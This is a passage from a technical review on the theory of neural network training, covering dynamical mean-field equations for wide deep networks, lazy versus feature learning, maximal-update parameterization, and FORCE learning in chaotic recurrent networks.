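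The last row is the counterpart of the memory term in a network with symmetric weights. Neuron $i$ in layer $l$ sends its backpropagated signal to neuron $j$ in layer $l-1$ through the initial weight $W_{ij}$. Training changes the activity of neuron $j$ in response, and this change returns to neuron $i$ through the same $W_{ij}$. The loops therefore do not cancel, and the strength of the feedback is again an average response:

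$$A^l_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \frac{1}{\gamma_0}\left\langle\frac{\partial\phi(h^l_\mu(t))}{\partial r^l_\alpha(s)}\right\rangle, \qquad B^l_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \frac{1}{\gamma_0}\left\langle\frac{\partial[\phi'(h^{l+1}_\mu)z^{l+1}_\mu](t)}{\partial u^{l+1}_\alpha(s)}\right\rangle.$$

At the two ends of the network there is nothing to respond, so $A^0 = B^L = 0$.

These terms can be as large as the learned terms, or larger. In a linear network with small $\gamma_0$, $A^1_{\mu\alpha}(t,s) = \Phi^0_{\mu\alpha}\,e_\alpha(s)$ to leading order, which equals the learned term beside it in the equation for the second hidden layer. In layer $l$, the $A$ term is $l-1$ times as large as the learned term. The $A$ term describes how learning in all the earlier layers reaches the neuron through its initial weights.

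Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the equations with the path integral. Averaging over $W^l(0)$ produces a term with $\Phi$, a term with $G$ and a cross term. The cross term appears because the forward and backward passes use the same matrix, and it produces $A$ and $B$. As in the recurrent network, the conjugate fields of $\Phi$ and $G$ vanish at the saddle point.

### Lazy and rich learning

At $\gamma_0 = 0$ the integrals disappear, so $h = u$ and $z = r$. Both are Gaussian and constant in time, and all kernels keep their initial values. In this regime, called lazy learning, the output still changes because many tiny weight changes add up. As in linear regression, the component of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$ decays as $e^{-\kappa t}$. The kernel depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the labels, so the hidden layers cannot adapt to the task.

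When $\gamma_0$ is positive, the kernels change during training and, if $\phi$ is nonlinear, the neurons are no longer Gaussian. In a trained network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, Bordelon and Pehlevan found a nearly Gaussian distribution of $h$ at small $\gamma_0$ and an asymmetric, heavy-tailed one at large $\gamma_0$. The feature kernel also developed blocks, which became more pronounced as $\gamma_0$ increased.

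The factor that divides the output determines which limit applies. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ instead of $N$ at a fixed learning rate gives $\gamma_0 = 1/\sqrt N$ (0.01 at a width of 10,000), so learning becomes lazy as the network grows. Keeping $\gamma_0$ fixed requires dividing by $N$, which also makes the initial output vanish as $1/\sqrt N$.

Small networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to match the output of one with three. With a small output multiplier, which corresponds to a large $\gamma_0$, the incoming weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. With an output multiplier 300 times as large, the weights hardly move, although the loss falls.

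Lazy networks often need many more examples than networks that learn features, but the lazy limit is still useful in practice. According to Simon and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that the fine-tuning of language models is close to this limit. Huang and Deng note that whether the transition between lazy and feature learning is sharp depends on the model. In the kernel theory the change is gradual, starting with corrections of order $\gamma_0^2$.

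### A two-layer linear network by hand

With one hidden layer, $A$ and $B$ vanish, $u$ and $r$ are constant in time, and the integral equations become differential equations. If $\phi$ is also linear, one can solve them by hand. Take a single training example with label $y$ and an input scaled so that $\Phi^0 = 1$. A hidden neuron then obeys

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \gamma_0\,e\,z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \gamma_0\,e\,h,$$

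where $h(0)$ and $z(0)$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The sum $h+z$ grows and the difference $h-z$ shrinks. With $\theta(t) = \gamma_0\int_0^te(s)\,ds$, the solution is

$$h = h(0)\cosh\theta + z(0)\sinh\theta, \qquad z = z(0)\cosh\theta + h(0)\sinh\theta.$$

Averaging over the initial values gives

$$\Phi^1 = G^1 = \cosh2\theta, \qquad f = \frac{\langle zh\rangle}{\gamma_0} = \frac{\sinh2\theta}{\gamma_0}.$$

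Since $\cosh^2 - \sinh^2 = 1$, the kernels depend only on the current output, $\Phi^1 = \sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2f^2}$. The neural tangent kernel is $\Phi^1 + G^1$, and so

$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2f^2}\;(y-f).$$

The table shows the result for $y = 1$. Its last column keeps only the first correction to lazy learning, $\Phi^1 \approx 1+\gamma_0^2f^2/2$.

| $\gamma_0$ | Time to reach $f = 0.9$ | Final $\Phi^1$ | Final $\Phi^1$, first correction only |
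|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10.05 | 51 |

Feature learning always speeds up training here. In the lazy limit, the error decays as $e^{-2t}$. When $\gamma_0y$ exceeds $\sqrt8 \approx 2.8$, learning accelerates for part of training, and for very large $\gamma_0$ the learning curve approaches the S-shape of logistic growth. At $\gamma_0 = 10$, the output grows at a rate of 2 initially and about 5 when it is halfway to the label.

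The calculation extends to $P$ examples whose inputs are perpendicular to each other, so that $\Phi^0$ is the identity matrix. The error then always points along the vector of labels $\mathbf y$, and the same equations hold for the part of $h$ in that direction. At the end of training,

$$\Phi^1 = I + \Big(\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2|\mathbf y|^2}-1\Big)\frac{\mathbf y\mathbf y^{\mathsf T}}{|\mathbf y|^2}.$$

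Suppose there are two examples, both labeled 1, and $\gamma_0 = 2$. The diagonal entries of the kernel grow from 1 to 2 and the off-diagonal entries from 0 to 1, so the hidden representations of the two examples end up with a correlation of 0.5. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the correlation is $-0.5$. In the lazy limit, the correlation stays at zero in both cases.

For other inputs the equations still close, although they need a computer:

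$$\frac{d\Phi^1}{dt} = \gamma_0^2\big(\Phi^0\mathbf e\mathbf f^{\mathsf T} + \mathbf f\mathbf e^{\mathsf T}\Phi^0\big), \qquad \frac{dG^1}{dt} = 2\gamma_0^2\,\mathbf f\cdot\mathbf e, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf e}{dt} = -\big(\Phi^1+G^1\Phi^0\big)\mathbf e.$$

The feature kernel starts at $\Phi^0$. (The paper gives the identity matrix as the initial value for any data, but this is correct only for perpendicular inputs of equal length.)

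### Weight decay

Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at some rate $\lambda$. In the one-example network, this adds $-\lambda h$ and $-\lambda z$ to the two equations, so $h+z$ grows at the rate $\gamma_0e-\lambda$. If $\gamma_0y < \lambda$, this rate is negative from the start, and the kernels and the output decay to zero. If $\gamma_0y > \lambda$, the output settles where the rate is zero, which leaves an error of $\lambda/\gamma_0$. For $\lambda = y = 1$, the final output is 0.5 at $\gamma_0 = 2$ and 0.9 at $\gamma_0 = 10$.

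A lazy network with weight decay therefore eventually loses everything it has learned, because its kernels come entirely from the initial weights and nothing replaces them as they shrink. Bordelon and Pehlevan confirmed this pattern in ReLU networks of width 1,000, where the final loss decreased as $\gamma_0$ increased. They also showed that such a network's final predictions match those of kernel regression with the final neural tangent kernel, so what the hidden layers have learned affects the predictions only through that kernel.

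### Solving the equations numerically

For deep linear networks, the kernels satisfy matrix equations, and solving these iteratively usually takes 5 to 10 iterations to converge. For a nonlinear $\phi$, Bordelon and Pehlevan use a sampling scheme like the one for recurrent networks with correlated weights. In each round, they compute $K$ from the current kernels on a grid of $T$ training times and integrate the equation for the outputs to get the errors $e_\mu(t)$. They then sample $u$ and $r$ in each layer, solve for $h$ and $z$, and average over the samples to update $\Phi$, $G$, $A$ and $B$. Each update mixes the new values with the old ones, for example with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

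A network with three hidden layers needs about 15 rounds. The mixing also reduces the number of samples needed in each round, because the estimates accumulate over rounds.

Memory and computing time are the main practical limitations. Every kernel is a matrix with $PT$ rows and columns, so memory grows as $P^2T^2$ and computing time as $P^3T^3$. With $P = 10$ examples and $T = 100$ time steps, each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. With 100 examples and 1,000 steps, it has 100,000, a single kernel needs 80 gigabytes in double precision, and the computation takes a million times longer than in the smaller case.

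Training a network of width $N$ takes a time of order $PN^2T$, so solving the equations is faster only if $N$ is much larger than $PT$. The equations take even longer to solve for convolutional networks, because every position in the image needs its own index. For images of 32 by 32 pixels at full resolution, the computing time grows by a factor of about a billion. The equations are therefore more useful for understanding training than as a substitute for it.

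### Comparison with finite networks

The most direct test used 10 images from CIFAR-10 and a $\tanh$ network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons. The solution matched the network's loss during training, the distributions of $h$ before and after training, and the kernels of all layers at all times.

Bordelon and Pehlevan then varied the width and compared the predicted and actual kernels using cosine similarity. Over 10 random initializations, agreement became nearly perfect at a width of about 500. Cosine similarity is a lenient measure because it is 1 whenever two kernels are proportional, even if their sizes differ, but the separate comparison at width 2,500 also covers size. The remaining deviations accumulate in the direction the signals travel, so they are largest in the last layers for $\Phi$ and in the first layers for $G$.

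All these datasets were tiny. For a larger task, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks with four hidden layers to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. Solving the equations would have been too expensive, so they tested only whether networks with 250 and 500 channels behave alike at the same $\gamma_0$. The curves for test loss, test error and the alignment of the last feature kernel with the labels largely coincided. This supports the claim that $\gamma_0$ is the right quantity to hold fixed, but it does not test the predicted kernels. (Doubling the width at fixed $\gamma_0$ means multiplying the paper's other parameter, $\gamma = \gamma_0\sqrt N$, by $\sqrt2$; its text divides instead.)

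With six hidden layers, loss and predictions still agreed across the two widths over a wide range of $\gamma_0$, while the kernels of the deeper layers differed more. Networks with a larger $\gamma_0$, and so stronger feature learning, learned faster on this task, but the final test accuracy of the six-layer network hardly depended on $\gamma_0$.

The theory also covers layers of different widths. If layer $l$ has $a_lN$ neurons, $\gamma_0/\sqrt{a_l}$ replaces $\gamma_0$ in its equations, so wider layers change less. Many convolutional networks have more channels in later layers. Bordelon and Pehlevan predict that most feature learning in such networks happens in the early layers, but they did not test this.

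### Where simpler approximations fail

Three approximations avoid solving the full equations, and all of them become exact as $\gamma_0$ goes to zero. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared them with a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples at $\gamma_0 = 1$. The full theory followed the network's loss curve, but none of the approximations did.

Keeping the kernels fixed ignores feature learning. In the two-layer example at $\gamma_0 = 3$, this approximation overestimates the time the output takes to reach 90 percent of the label by a factor of almost two.

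Gradient independence sets $A = B = 0$, which is equivalent to using one random matrix in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues assumed this for networks at initialization, where it works well because $h$ does not yet depend on $z$. During training, it underestimates how much the kernels change. The leading-order result for linear networks shows why this gets worse with depth. In the fifth hidden layer, the approximation drops four fifths of the bracket that multiplies $z$ in the equation for $h$. The approximation is exact for networks with a single hidden layer.

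Perturbation theory expands the kernels in powers of $\gamma_0^2$ and keeps the first correction. In the table for the two-layer network, this correction is accurate to 6 percent at $\gamma_0 = 1$ but gives a final kernel five times too large at $\gamma_0 = 10$. Adding more terms does not help at $\gamma_0 = 10$, because the series for $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2y^2}$ converges only for $\gamma_0y$ up to 1. The method's computing time grows as $P^4T$, which exceeds that of the full theory when $T$ is smaller than $\sqrt P$.

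Bordelon and Pehlevan find from the expansion that the relative change of the neural tangent kernel grows with depth $L$ as $L\gamma_0^2$. In the usual lazy scaling, $\gamma_0 = 1/\sqrt N$, so the change grows as $L/N$. A deep network of moderate width therefore learns some features even when its scaling is nominally lazy.

### Tensor Programs and maximal-update parameterization

Greg Yang and Edward Hu had derived the infinite-width limit with feature learning in 2021 using a different method, Tensor Programs. It expresses all of training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each neuron separately, then finds the limit of each step in turn. At $\gamma_0 = 1$ and with discrete training steps, Bordelon and Pehlevan recover the same random process for the neurons. This agreement with a method that rests on theorems is reassuring because their path integral is not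 rigorous. Their sampling scheme also makes the limit easier to compute, since the exact calculation in Yang and Hu's form takes time exponential in the number of steps.

For two-layer networks, the equations also agree with an older mean-field theory by Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen, in which a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of the neurons' weights changes during training.

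Yang and Hu studied how to choose a network's settings as its width $N$ grows. As Simon and colleagues explain, Yang and Hu write each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example $\eta = \eta_0N^c$ for the learning rate, and determine which exponents allow stable and nontrivial training. For every such choice of exponents, the features either stay frozen or evolve in the infinite-width limit. The choice that lets them evolve in every layer is the maximal-update parameterization, or μP, which has the same feature dynamics as the network in this section at fixed $\gamma_0$.

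If training approaches a limit as the width grows, the best value of $\eta_0$ does too, so engineers can tune it on a small model and use it for a large one. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate keeps falling as the width increases. Simon and colleagues show both patterns for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained on Wikipedia articles. With μP, the best learning rate was nearly the same at all widths.

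The existence of a limit does not explain why the transfer works so well, because real models have widths much smaller than their dataset sizes and may be far from that limit. The transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width grows. Simon and colleagues report that work from 2024 and 2025 suggests a few statistics of the network's spectra stabilize early as width grows and approximately determine the best settings, but the explanation is still incomplete.

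### Finite width, great depth and transformers

In a finite network the kernels vary between initializations by order $1/\sqrt N$, as $C$ does in a recurrent network. The second derivatives of the path integral's exponent at the saddle point determine the covariances of these variations. Bordelon and Pehlevan developed this approach in 2023, and other groups have calculated finite-width effects with different methods. In networks without skip connections, the ratio of depth to width matters, so taking the depth to infinity as well requires care.

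Very deep networks normally have skip connections: each layer adds its output to a running sum instead of replacing it. To keep the sum finite, one has to scale down each layer's contribution. Two choices lead to different limits:

| Factor per layer | Limit as the depth grows |
|---|---|
| $1/\text{depth}$ | The sum changes smoothly from layer to layer, as in an ordinary differential equation |
| $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$ | The sum also performs a random walk, as in a stochastic differential equation |

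The random contributions of the initial weights partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of the depth. The first factor therefore makes this total vanish in the limit, while the second keeps it at order one. Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained with the two scalings arrive at qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit is more important. The same approach has also allowed settings to transfer between networks of different depths, as well as different widths.

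Transformers have other dimensions that can grow. These include the number of heads, the head size and the context length of their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. Some models also contain mixture-of-experts layers, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The number, size and sparsity of the experts can grow too. Theorists have studied several of the limits in which these dimensions become large, but how the limits interact is still largely an open question.

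According to Simon and colleagues, theorists commonly believe that a practical network is a noisy, coarse approximation to an infinite one, and that making it finite saves computation but usually worsens performance. They call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else provides could refute it. For now it is a working assumption, without a precise formulation or a proof.

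Another limitation is that $P$ stays fixed while $N$ goes to infinity. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so this limit cannot describe how the loss of a large model depends on model size and dataset size together. Describing this dependence requires letting both sizes grow in proportion and treating the data as random again, as in the previous section. In their 2026 review, Bordelon and Pehlevan do this for deep linear networks that learn features, with the number of examples, the input dimension and the width all of comparable size. The response functions then depend on both times, not just on their difference, because the weight matrices change during training.

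Helias and colleagues also let the width and the dataset grow together, but they describe the distribution of networks after very long training with added noise, which is equivalent to Bayesian inference. This removes time from the problem and lets them treat nonlinear networks, although it does not describe the path that training takes. For networks trained with such noise, taking the width to infinity before or after the training time may give different results, and Bordelon and Pehlevan leave the relation between the two orders as an open problem.

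## A chaotic network with a learned feedback loop

To generate a pattern without any input, a reservoir needs a loop that returns the output of its trained readout to the neurons. Suppose the output is

$$\kappa(t) = \frac1N\sum_j n_j\,\phi(x_j(t)),$$

and neuron $i$ receives it with a fixed random weight $m_i$. The network then obeys

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j\Big(J_{ij} + \frac{m_in_j}{N}\Big)\phi(x_j).$$

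The loop therefore adds a rank-one matrix to the random weights. Its columns are all multiples of $m$ and its rows are all multiples of $n$. Each entry is of order $1/N$, but together the entries give every neuron an input of order one. Training changes only $n$. *full-FORCE* points out that this restricts learning, because the change in the effective weights has rank one and is tied to the readout.

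### FORCE learning

A feedback loop makes training harder. Changing $n$ changes the output immediately, but the new output then feeds back into the network and alters the activity that the readout depends on, so an adjustment that reduces the error now can increase it later. Earlier methods avoided this problem by clamping the loop, which means feeding back the target instead of the actual output during training. However, clamped training never exposes the network to the small errors that it will have to correct on its own afterwards.

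Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, left the feedback loop intact during training. Their method, FORCE learning, updates the readout weights so fast that the error is small from the start. If the weights start at zero, the first update reduces the error to a fraction $a/(a+\sum_i\phi_i^2)$ of the target, where $a$ is a parameter between 1 and 100 in practice. For 1,000 neurons with a mean squared output of 0.25 and $a = 10$, the remaining error is about 4 percent of the target. Further training reduces the weight changes needed to keep the error small, until the network can produce the target with fixed weights.

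FORCE works on initially chaotic networks because the output fed back to them is close to the target and acts as an input that suppresses chaos. Sussillo and Abbott trained such networks to produce periodic signals and trajectories of the Lorenz system. Learning failed for a low-amplitude sine wave because the feedback was too weak to control the chaos.

### Random weights plus one structured direction

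Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out the mean-field theory for fixed vectors $m$ and $n$ that are independent of $J$. The output $\kappa$ is an average over all neurons, so it is self-averaging, and the effective equation gains a single term:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \eta(t) + m\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \langle n\,\phi(x)\rangle.$$

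Let $m$ and $n$ be Gaussian with mean zero, let $m$ have variance 1, and let $\rho = \langle mn\rangle$ be their overlap. In a steady regime, integrating over the Gaussian variables gives

$$\kappa = \rho\,\kappa\,\langle\phi'\rangle, \qquad \Delta - \frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2} = g^2C(\tau) + \kappa^2.$$

Either $\kappa$ is zero or $\langle\phi'\rangle = 1/\rho$. Since the slope of $\tanh$ is at most one, the second case requires $\rho > 1$. The overlap $\rho$ alone then determines the variance $\Delta_0$, and the random weights determine how much of that variance is due to $\kappa$. At a fixed point, $\kappa^2 = \Delta_0 - g^2\langle\phi^2\rangle$. For $\rho = 2$, $\Delta_0$ is 1.79, and $\kappa$ falls from 1.34 without random weights to 1.13 at $g = 1$. The network changes from a fixed point to chaos when $g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle$ reaches one.

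| Overlap $\rho$ | Gain $g$ | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1 | Silence |
| 0.5 | Above 1 | Chaos with $\kappa = 0$ |
| 2 | Below 1.65 | Two structured fixed points, with opposite signs of $\kappa$ |
| 2 | 1.65 to 1.95 | Structured chaos, also with either sign of $\kappa$ |
| 2 | Above 1.95 | Chaos with $\kappa = 0$ |

In structured chaos, each neuron fluctuates around its own average, $m_i\kappa$. If all the entries of $m$ and $n$ are equal and positive, the rank-one part is a positive mean weight, and these states are the persistent activity and synchronous chaos of the excitatory–inhibitory networks. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used simulations to determine which chaotic solutions are stable.

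With $\rho = 0$, a signal along $m$ does not return through $n$. Landau and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Coherent chaos in a recurrent neural network with structured connectivity*, used such a pair of orthogonal patterns to produce chaotic fluctuations that many neurons share. One pattern sums the local fluctuations and drives the other, and the chaos persists because there is no feedback loop. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic instead built networks that perform tasks, and two rank-one terms were enough for one that accumulates evidence from whichever of two stimuli the context selects.

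The assumption that $n$ is independent of $J$ fails for a trained readout, because training computes $n$ from activity that depends on $J$. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic report that their theory still works well for networks trained to produce a constant output. But a theory of the training itself has to include the dependence of $n$ on $J$.

### Learning slowly toward a constant target

Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, does this for a readout that learns slowly. In the notation used here, the readout starts at zero and changes according to

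$$\frac{dn_i}{dt} = \alpha\,\big[\kappa^* - \kappa(t)\big]\,\phi(x_i(t)),$$

where $\kappa^*$ is a constant target and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The readout is thus a weighted sum of the network's past outputs. Inserting it into the definition of $\kappa$ gives

$$\kappa(t) = \alpha\int_0^t\big[\kappa^*-\kappa(s)\big]\,C(t,s)\,ds.$$

The dependence of $n$ on the random weights therefore enters only through the autocorrelation function. A single neuron has an effect of order $1/N$ on $\kappa$, so it experiences the loop as an outside signal, and there is no memory term:

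$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\Big)\Delta(t,s) = g^2C(t,s) + \kappa(t)\,\kappa(s).$$

With the usual Gaussian integral for $C$, the equations are closed.

Vaidya uses feedback weights of size $1/\sqrt N$ and a raw output of $\sqrt N\,\kappa$, so a target of $\kappa^* = 1$ means a raw output of $\sqrt N$. In a network of 5,000 neurons, the raw target is about 71 and a typical feedback weight is 0.014. Their product is of order one, which makes the learned feedback as strong as the random input at any network size. The feedback would vanish and the network would stay chaotic if the raw target were fixed as $N$ grew, while a raw target that grew faster than $\sqrt N$ would make the feedback overwhelm the chaos almost immediately. Sussillo and Abbott achieve the same balance with a target and feedback weights that are both of order one.

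### Fast and slow correlations

Vaidya's main example has $g = 1.3$ and $\alpha = 0.007$. The untrained network's correlations decay within 20 to 30 time constants, while learning takes place over about $1/\alpha \approx 140$. This separation of timescales makes it possible to solve the equations in two parts.

For short lags, $\kappa$ is practically constant, and the equation is the stationary one with $\kappa^2$ added. Its solution $C_{\text{fast}}$ decays from its value at zero lag to a plateau. For long lags, everything changes so slowly that the derivatives are negligible, which leaves

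$$\Delta(t,s) = g^2C(t,s) + \kappa(t)\,\kappa(s).$$

This determines how the plateau, $C_{\text{slow}}$, changes with the two times. The full function is approximately

$$C(t,s) \approx \big[C_{\text{fast}}(t-s) - C_{\text{fast}}(\infty)\big] + C_{\text{slow}}(t,s).$$

At first there is almost no plateau, and the output is $\alpha\kappa^*$ times the integral of the decaying $C$. Without a plateau, the output would soon stop growing, because readout changes made 50 time constants ago fit a pattern of activity that has since disappeared. After 25 time constants, $\kappa$ is only 0.033.

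The feedback then changes this, even though an output of 0.033 adds only 0.001 to the variance directly. By the time the output reaches that size, the plateau of $\Delta$ is about 0.05, because the random weights amplify a weak constant pattern by a factor of $1/(1-g^2\langle\phi'\rangle^2)$, which is large when $g\langle\phi'\rangle$ is just below one, as it is here. Once there is a plateau, present activity resembles past activity, so earlier changes to the readout remain useful. The output therefore grows, which raises the plateau further.

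In the picture of a particle in a potential, feedback adds the term $\kappa^2\Delta$ to the potential of the 1988 network. The hilltop where the particle comes to rest then moves from $\Delta = 0$ to a positive value, which is the height of the plateau. As $\kappa$ increases, the valley between the hilltop and the starting point becomes narrower and shallower. At a critical output $\kappa_c$, the valley disappears and the hilltop coincides with the starting point. $\Delta$ then no longer decays at short lags, so the chaotic fluctuations are gone and only the slow changes due to learning remain.

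The separation of time scales is least reliable near this point, because the curvature of the potential at the hilltop goes to zero there and the fast decay becomes slow. The fluctuations also shrink to zero, which should limit the error.

### The critical output

When the valley disappears, both the slope and the curvature of the potential are zero at $\Delta_0$. These two conditions are

$$\Delta_0 = g^2\langle\phi^2\rangle + \kappa_c^2, \qquad g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle = 1.$$

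For $g = 1.3$, the second condition requires $\langle\phi'^2\rangle = 0.592$. With $\phi = \tanh$ this happens at $\Delta_0 = 0.502$, where $\langle\phi^2\rangle = 0.274$. The first condition then gives

$$\kappa_c^2 = 0.502 - 1.69\times0.274 = 0.038, \qquad \kappa_c = 0.196,$$

in agreement with the value of 0.2 that Vaidya reports. Chaos therefore ends when the output has covered only a fifth of the distance to its target. For $g$ just above one, expanding both conditions gives $\kappa_c \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt3}(g-1)^{3/2}$.

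The learning rate affects when the output reaches $\kappa_c$ but not the value of $\kappa_c$. The stability condition is the familiar one for a network with constant random inputs, here of variance $\kappa_c^2$. Vaidya adds an explanation of how a learning network reaches this condition without anyone adjusting the strength of the input.

Suppressing stronger chaos requires a larger output. At $g = 2$ the two equations give $\kappa_c = 1.28$, so the neurons would still be chaotic even if the output reached the target $\kappa^* = 1$. A target of this size can suppress chaos only for gains below about 1.85.

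Fournier and Urbani (2023), in *Statistical physics of learning in high-dimensional chaotic systems*, found the same type of limit for FORCE learning. They developed a dynamical mean-field theory of the algorithm for a simpler chaotic system, in which products of two variables drive each variable. For a constant target $f_0$, they argued that learning succeeds only if a constant drive of size $f_0$ suppresses the chaos. This gives a maximum coupling of

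$$g_c = \frac{(2f_0^2)^{1/6}}{\sqrt3},$$

or 0.648 for $f_0 = 1$. (This coupling multiplies a different random term, so its values are not comparable with the gains above.) When they solved the full equations for the training process, the output stayed at the target after training for couplings up to a limit between 0.64 and 0.65. For periodic targets, longer training brought the system closer to an attractor that produces the target.

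The more realistic networks simulated in *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks*, each with 2,000 neurons, also had a limit. They could not learn when the random internal weights were too strong, whether the neurons were spiking or had continuous firing rates.

### How well the simulations support the theory

Vaidya simulated 33 networks of 5,000 neurons at $g = 1.3$, each already chaotic when learning began. The output rose to the target, but when it started to rise varied considerably from run to run. The theory predicts a single trajectory, and therefore no spread in this timing.

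To compare the runs with the theory, Vaidya shifted each run in time so that all of them reached $\kappa = 0.8$ at the same moment. The average output and the average $C(t,t)$ then agreed closely with the predicted curves. This agreement supports the predicted shape of the rise but does not test when the rise begins. The alignment also makes the output curves meet at 0.8 regardless of what the theory predicts.

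The critical output is a better test because it is a value of $\kappa$ rather than a time, so it does not depend on the alignment. In the individual runs, the fluctuations disappeared at an output of about 0.2, as predicted. Also as expected, the correlation between different times, $C(t,s)$, fell to a plateau within about 20 time constants before the transition, and this fast decay was absent afterwards.

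The low dimension of weakly chaotic activity may explain the spread in starting times. In a finite network, $C(t,s)$ at long lags fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of $C(0)/\sqrt{D_{PR}}$. The formula for the participation ratio near the onset of chaos gives $D_{PR} \approx 30$ for these networks, so the standard deviation is about 0.04. This is comparable to the plateau that learning first depends on, so chance correlations could easily speed up or delay the start of learning. If this explanation is right, the spread should shrink slowly as $N$ grows. Vaidya's simulations cover only one network size, one gain and one learning rate, so they cannot confirm it.

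### Whether the output stays at the target

Vaidya's theory describes the network while the readout is still learning. Rivkind and Barak (2015), in *Local Dynamics in Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what happens to a small output error once the readout is fixed. They considered readouts fitted by least squares with the loop clamped to the target. For a single constant target, such a readout is proportional to the network's activity at that target.

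A stable clamped network, with $g^2\langle\phi'^2\rangle < 1$, is not enough, because closing the loop can create a new instability. Rivkind and Barak found that closing the loop changes only one eigenvalue of the linearized equation. For Gaussian feedback weights, it can be written as

$$\lambda_{\text{out}} = -1 + \frac{\langle x\,\phi(x)\,\phi'(x)\rangle}{\langle\phi(x)^2\rangle}.$$

For $\tanh$, $x\phi'$ is always smaller in magnitude than $\phi$, so $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ is negative and the output returns to the target. If neurons instead output zero below a positive threshold and respond linearly above it, $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ is always positive and the simple readout fails. Methods such as FORCE can sometimes stabilize targets of this kind because they keep adjusting the readout while the loop is closed.

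For Vaidya's parameters at $\kappa = 1$, the formula gives $\lambda_{\text{out}} = -0.65$, so an error in the output decays in about 1.5 time constants. Disturbances of the neurons' activity take up to 4.6 time constants to decay. At the edge of chaos, the decay time for neural activity diverges while the decay time for the output stays finite. Rivkind and Barak suggest that this could explain how an animal's behavior can remain stable while the neural activity behind it varies.

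Several targets are harder to learn than one. With $M$ constant targets, closing the loop changes $M$ eigenvalues, which can be complex. In a network with targets of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, Rivkind and Barak found growing oscillations around the lowest target at $g = 1$. At $g = 0.9$ the same target was stable, but the network responded most strongly to inputs near one frequency.

Training leaves the internal weights $J$ fixed in all these models. In Vaidya's network, it changes a typical effective weight by roughly 0.0003, compared with a random weight of 0.018, and all the changes lie along the fixed feedback vector $m$. The network must therefore build its output from the patterns that its random weights and a single feedback signal can produce. *full-FORCE* cites studies in which networks trained this way needed many more neurons than networks trained with gradients for tasks such as speech recognition.

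## Training the recurrent weights

Gradient descent on the recurrent weights $J$ themselves removes this restriction, but it is the hardest case for a theory because the same matrix acts at every moment of the activity. Let $\delta_i(t)$ be the change in the error $E$ per unit of small push to neuron $i$ at time $t$. For a standard network that runs for a time $T$,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial J_{ij}} = \int_0^T\delta_i(t)\,\phi(x_j(t))\,dt, \qquad -\frac{d\delta_i}{dt} = -\delta_i + \phi'(x_i)\sum_j J_{ji}\,\delta_j + \epsilon_i(t),$$

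where $\epsilon_i(t)$ is the direct effect of neuron $i$ on the output error at time $t$. This calculation is called backpropagation through time. The signals $\delta$ travel backward through the transposed matrix, and in a chaotic network they grow along the way at the rate of the largest Lyapunov exponent.

A neuron's state now depends on two times, the activity time $t$ and the training time $s$. The initial random weights carry signals forward and backward at every activity time, so a neuron's past affects its current state through many passes over the same connections.

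The change that training makes to $J$ is often much simpler than $J$ itself. In 2020 Friedrich Schuessler and colleagues found that low-rank matrices describe this change well, although nothing in the training algorithm requires the change to be low-rank. The formula for the gradient suggests why. If the signals $\delta(t)$ stay within three directions throughout a simple task, the gradient has a rank of at most three. The random initial weights still mattered, because they made learning faster and the trained networks relied on correlations between the initial weights and the learned change. In *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues note that Schuessler's group analyzed linear networks on tasks that depend only on the final, constant output. Their own theory covers a task in which timing matters.

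### Learning to remember

The network is linear and receives a single white-noise input $\xi(t)$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + Jx + u\,\xi(t), \qquad y = v\cdot x, \qquad f(t) = v^{\mathsf T}e^{(J-1)t}u.$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ hold the read-in and readout weights. The output $y$ is a weighted sum of past inputs, with weight $f(t)$ on the input from time $t$ ago. The target for $f$ is $f_*(t) = e^{-c_*t}$, so $c_* = 0.1$ means remembering inputs for about ten time constants. For white-noise input, the mean squared error is $\int(f-f_*)^2dt$, and the loss is half of this.

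Suppose that $J$ has a small initial gain $g$, and that $u$ and $v$ are random vectors of length about $g$. To leading order, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{ds} = \frac{v}{1+c_*}, \qquad \frac{dv}{ds} = \frac{u}{1+c_*}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{ds} = \frac{v\,u^{\mathsf T}}{(1+c_*)^2}.$$

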